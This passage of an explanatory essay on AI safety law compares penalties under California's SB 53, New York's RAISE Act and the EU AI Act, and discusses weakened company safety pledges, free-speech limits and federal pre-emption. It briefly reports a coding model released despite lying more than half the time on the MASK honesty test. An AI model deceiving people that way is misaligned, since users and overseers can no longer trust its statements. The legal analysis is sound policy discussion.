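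The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The Commission can also fine a developer that answers a request for documents with misleading information. It does not appear to have fined a developer under these provisions yet. Companies that build products on a model can file a formal complaint about its developer, but the nurse cannot make the Commission act.

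| Law | Must the lie matter to a buyer? | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act | Probably not | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Usually | National authorities and, in many cases, consumer groups | Varies by country | In force |
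| AI Act, systemic risk duties | No | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines since August 2026 |

### Promising less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to make fewer. Anthropic provides the clearest evidence. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The new document defines levels of risk, but she says it attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained outside the legally binding framework. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause.

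The timing of the compliance framework strongly suggests that the law influenced it. The law is a weaker explanation for the abandoned pause, because Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher's organization also campaigns for stricter rules. A company may keep a legal document short for innocent reasons, such as needing to revise its research plans often.

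Moving promises to another document only partly protects a developer. Anthropic probably can't be penalized under SB 53 just for departing from its Responsible Scaling Policy. But if it falsely told the public that it was following the policy, it would be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and the first part of the ban covers such statements wherever the company makes them.

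Developers were also interpreting their frameworks loosely before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, xAI pledged not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, explaining that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A specific promise can be worth very little if it is purely voluntary, so a vague promise that a company must keep should be compared with a precise one that it can ignore.

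Binding frameworks may also affect how companies judge their own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "enormous" pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A legal penalty could add to that pressure. OpenAI's defense of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on such a conclusion, and neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires an independent expert to check these conclusions.

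Companies might also talk less about danger. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raises the objection that the safest way to avoid a misleading statement is to say nothing about the subject in interviews and on websites. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring large developers to publish frameworks and risk assessment summaries. The ban also exempts honest and reasonable warnings, even if they later prove wrong.

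Other laws may do more to discourage candor. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs cite Altman's old remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. They also cite an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is a roughly 25% chance things will go "really, really badly". Like Florida, they use these warnings as evidence that the companies know their products are dangerous.

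### Free speech

SB 53 punishes false statements and requires companies to publish information, and the First Amendment limits these two kinds of rules differently. In *Alvarez*, a plurality of the Supreme Court rejected the idea that the Constitution never protects lies. They suggested that the government could have exposed false claims about military medals by publishing a list of the people who had won them. That remedy would not work for most safety claims, because outsiders can't see which tests a company ran. Two other justices, who agreed with the result, noted that many valid laws against lying cover only lies that are material or likely to cause a specific harm.

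A developer's web page for business customers is probably commercial speech under *Kasky v. Nike*, and the state can ban false commercial speech. But SB 53 would also apply to a policy essay assuring voters that the company's models posed little danger. A judge might demand a much stronger justification for penalizing the essay, although the materiality requirement and the good-faith exception would help the state defend the law. The state could more easily punish a false claim in the essay that the company had run a particular test than an optimistic forecast.

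Companies could challenge the duty to publish a framework under a different precedent. A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to reveal their opinions on controversial subjects. In 2025, the state agreed not to enforce them.

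A developer could argue that deciding which AI capabilities might cause a catastrophe is also a controversial opinion. California could answer that it wants to know about the company's own safety procedures, not its views on what other people may say, and that businesses routinely have to disclose facts about dangerous products. That difference seems real, though it is weaker for the parts of a framework that explain why a risk is acceptable. If a court struck down the duty to publish, the ban on false statements could survive, because SB 53 says its remaining parts stay in force. California could then still prohibit lying about safety and require developers to report to its officials, but it could no longer use SB 53 to make them publish their safety frameworks.

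### Federal law

Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

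Congress has not passed such a law, and no court appears to have blocked SB 53. The FTC's proposed policy statement mainly covers state laws that make developers change their systems' answers, which SB 53 does not do.

Developers reasonably object to following different rules in every state. A federal law could solve this by adopting the California ban nationwide and letting state attorneys general enforce it. If Congress instead pre-empted the state laws without replacing them, a suit over a lie about catastrophic risk would again depend on finding a buyer or investor to whom the lie mattered.

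SB 53 also has a narrower exception for cases where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If a defense contract required a developer to keep certain safety tests secret, for example, the developer might not have to publish the results. The attorney general would then have to determine whether the contract required secrecy or the company just preferred it.
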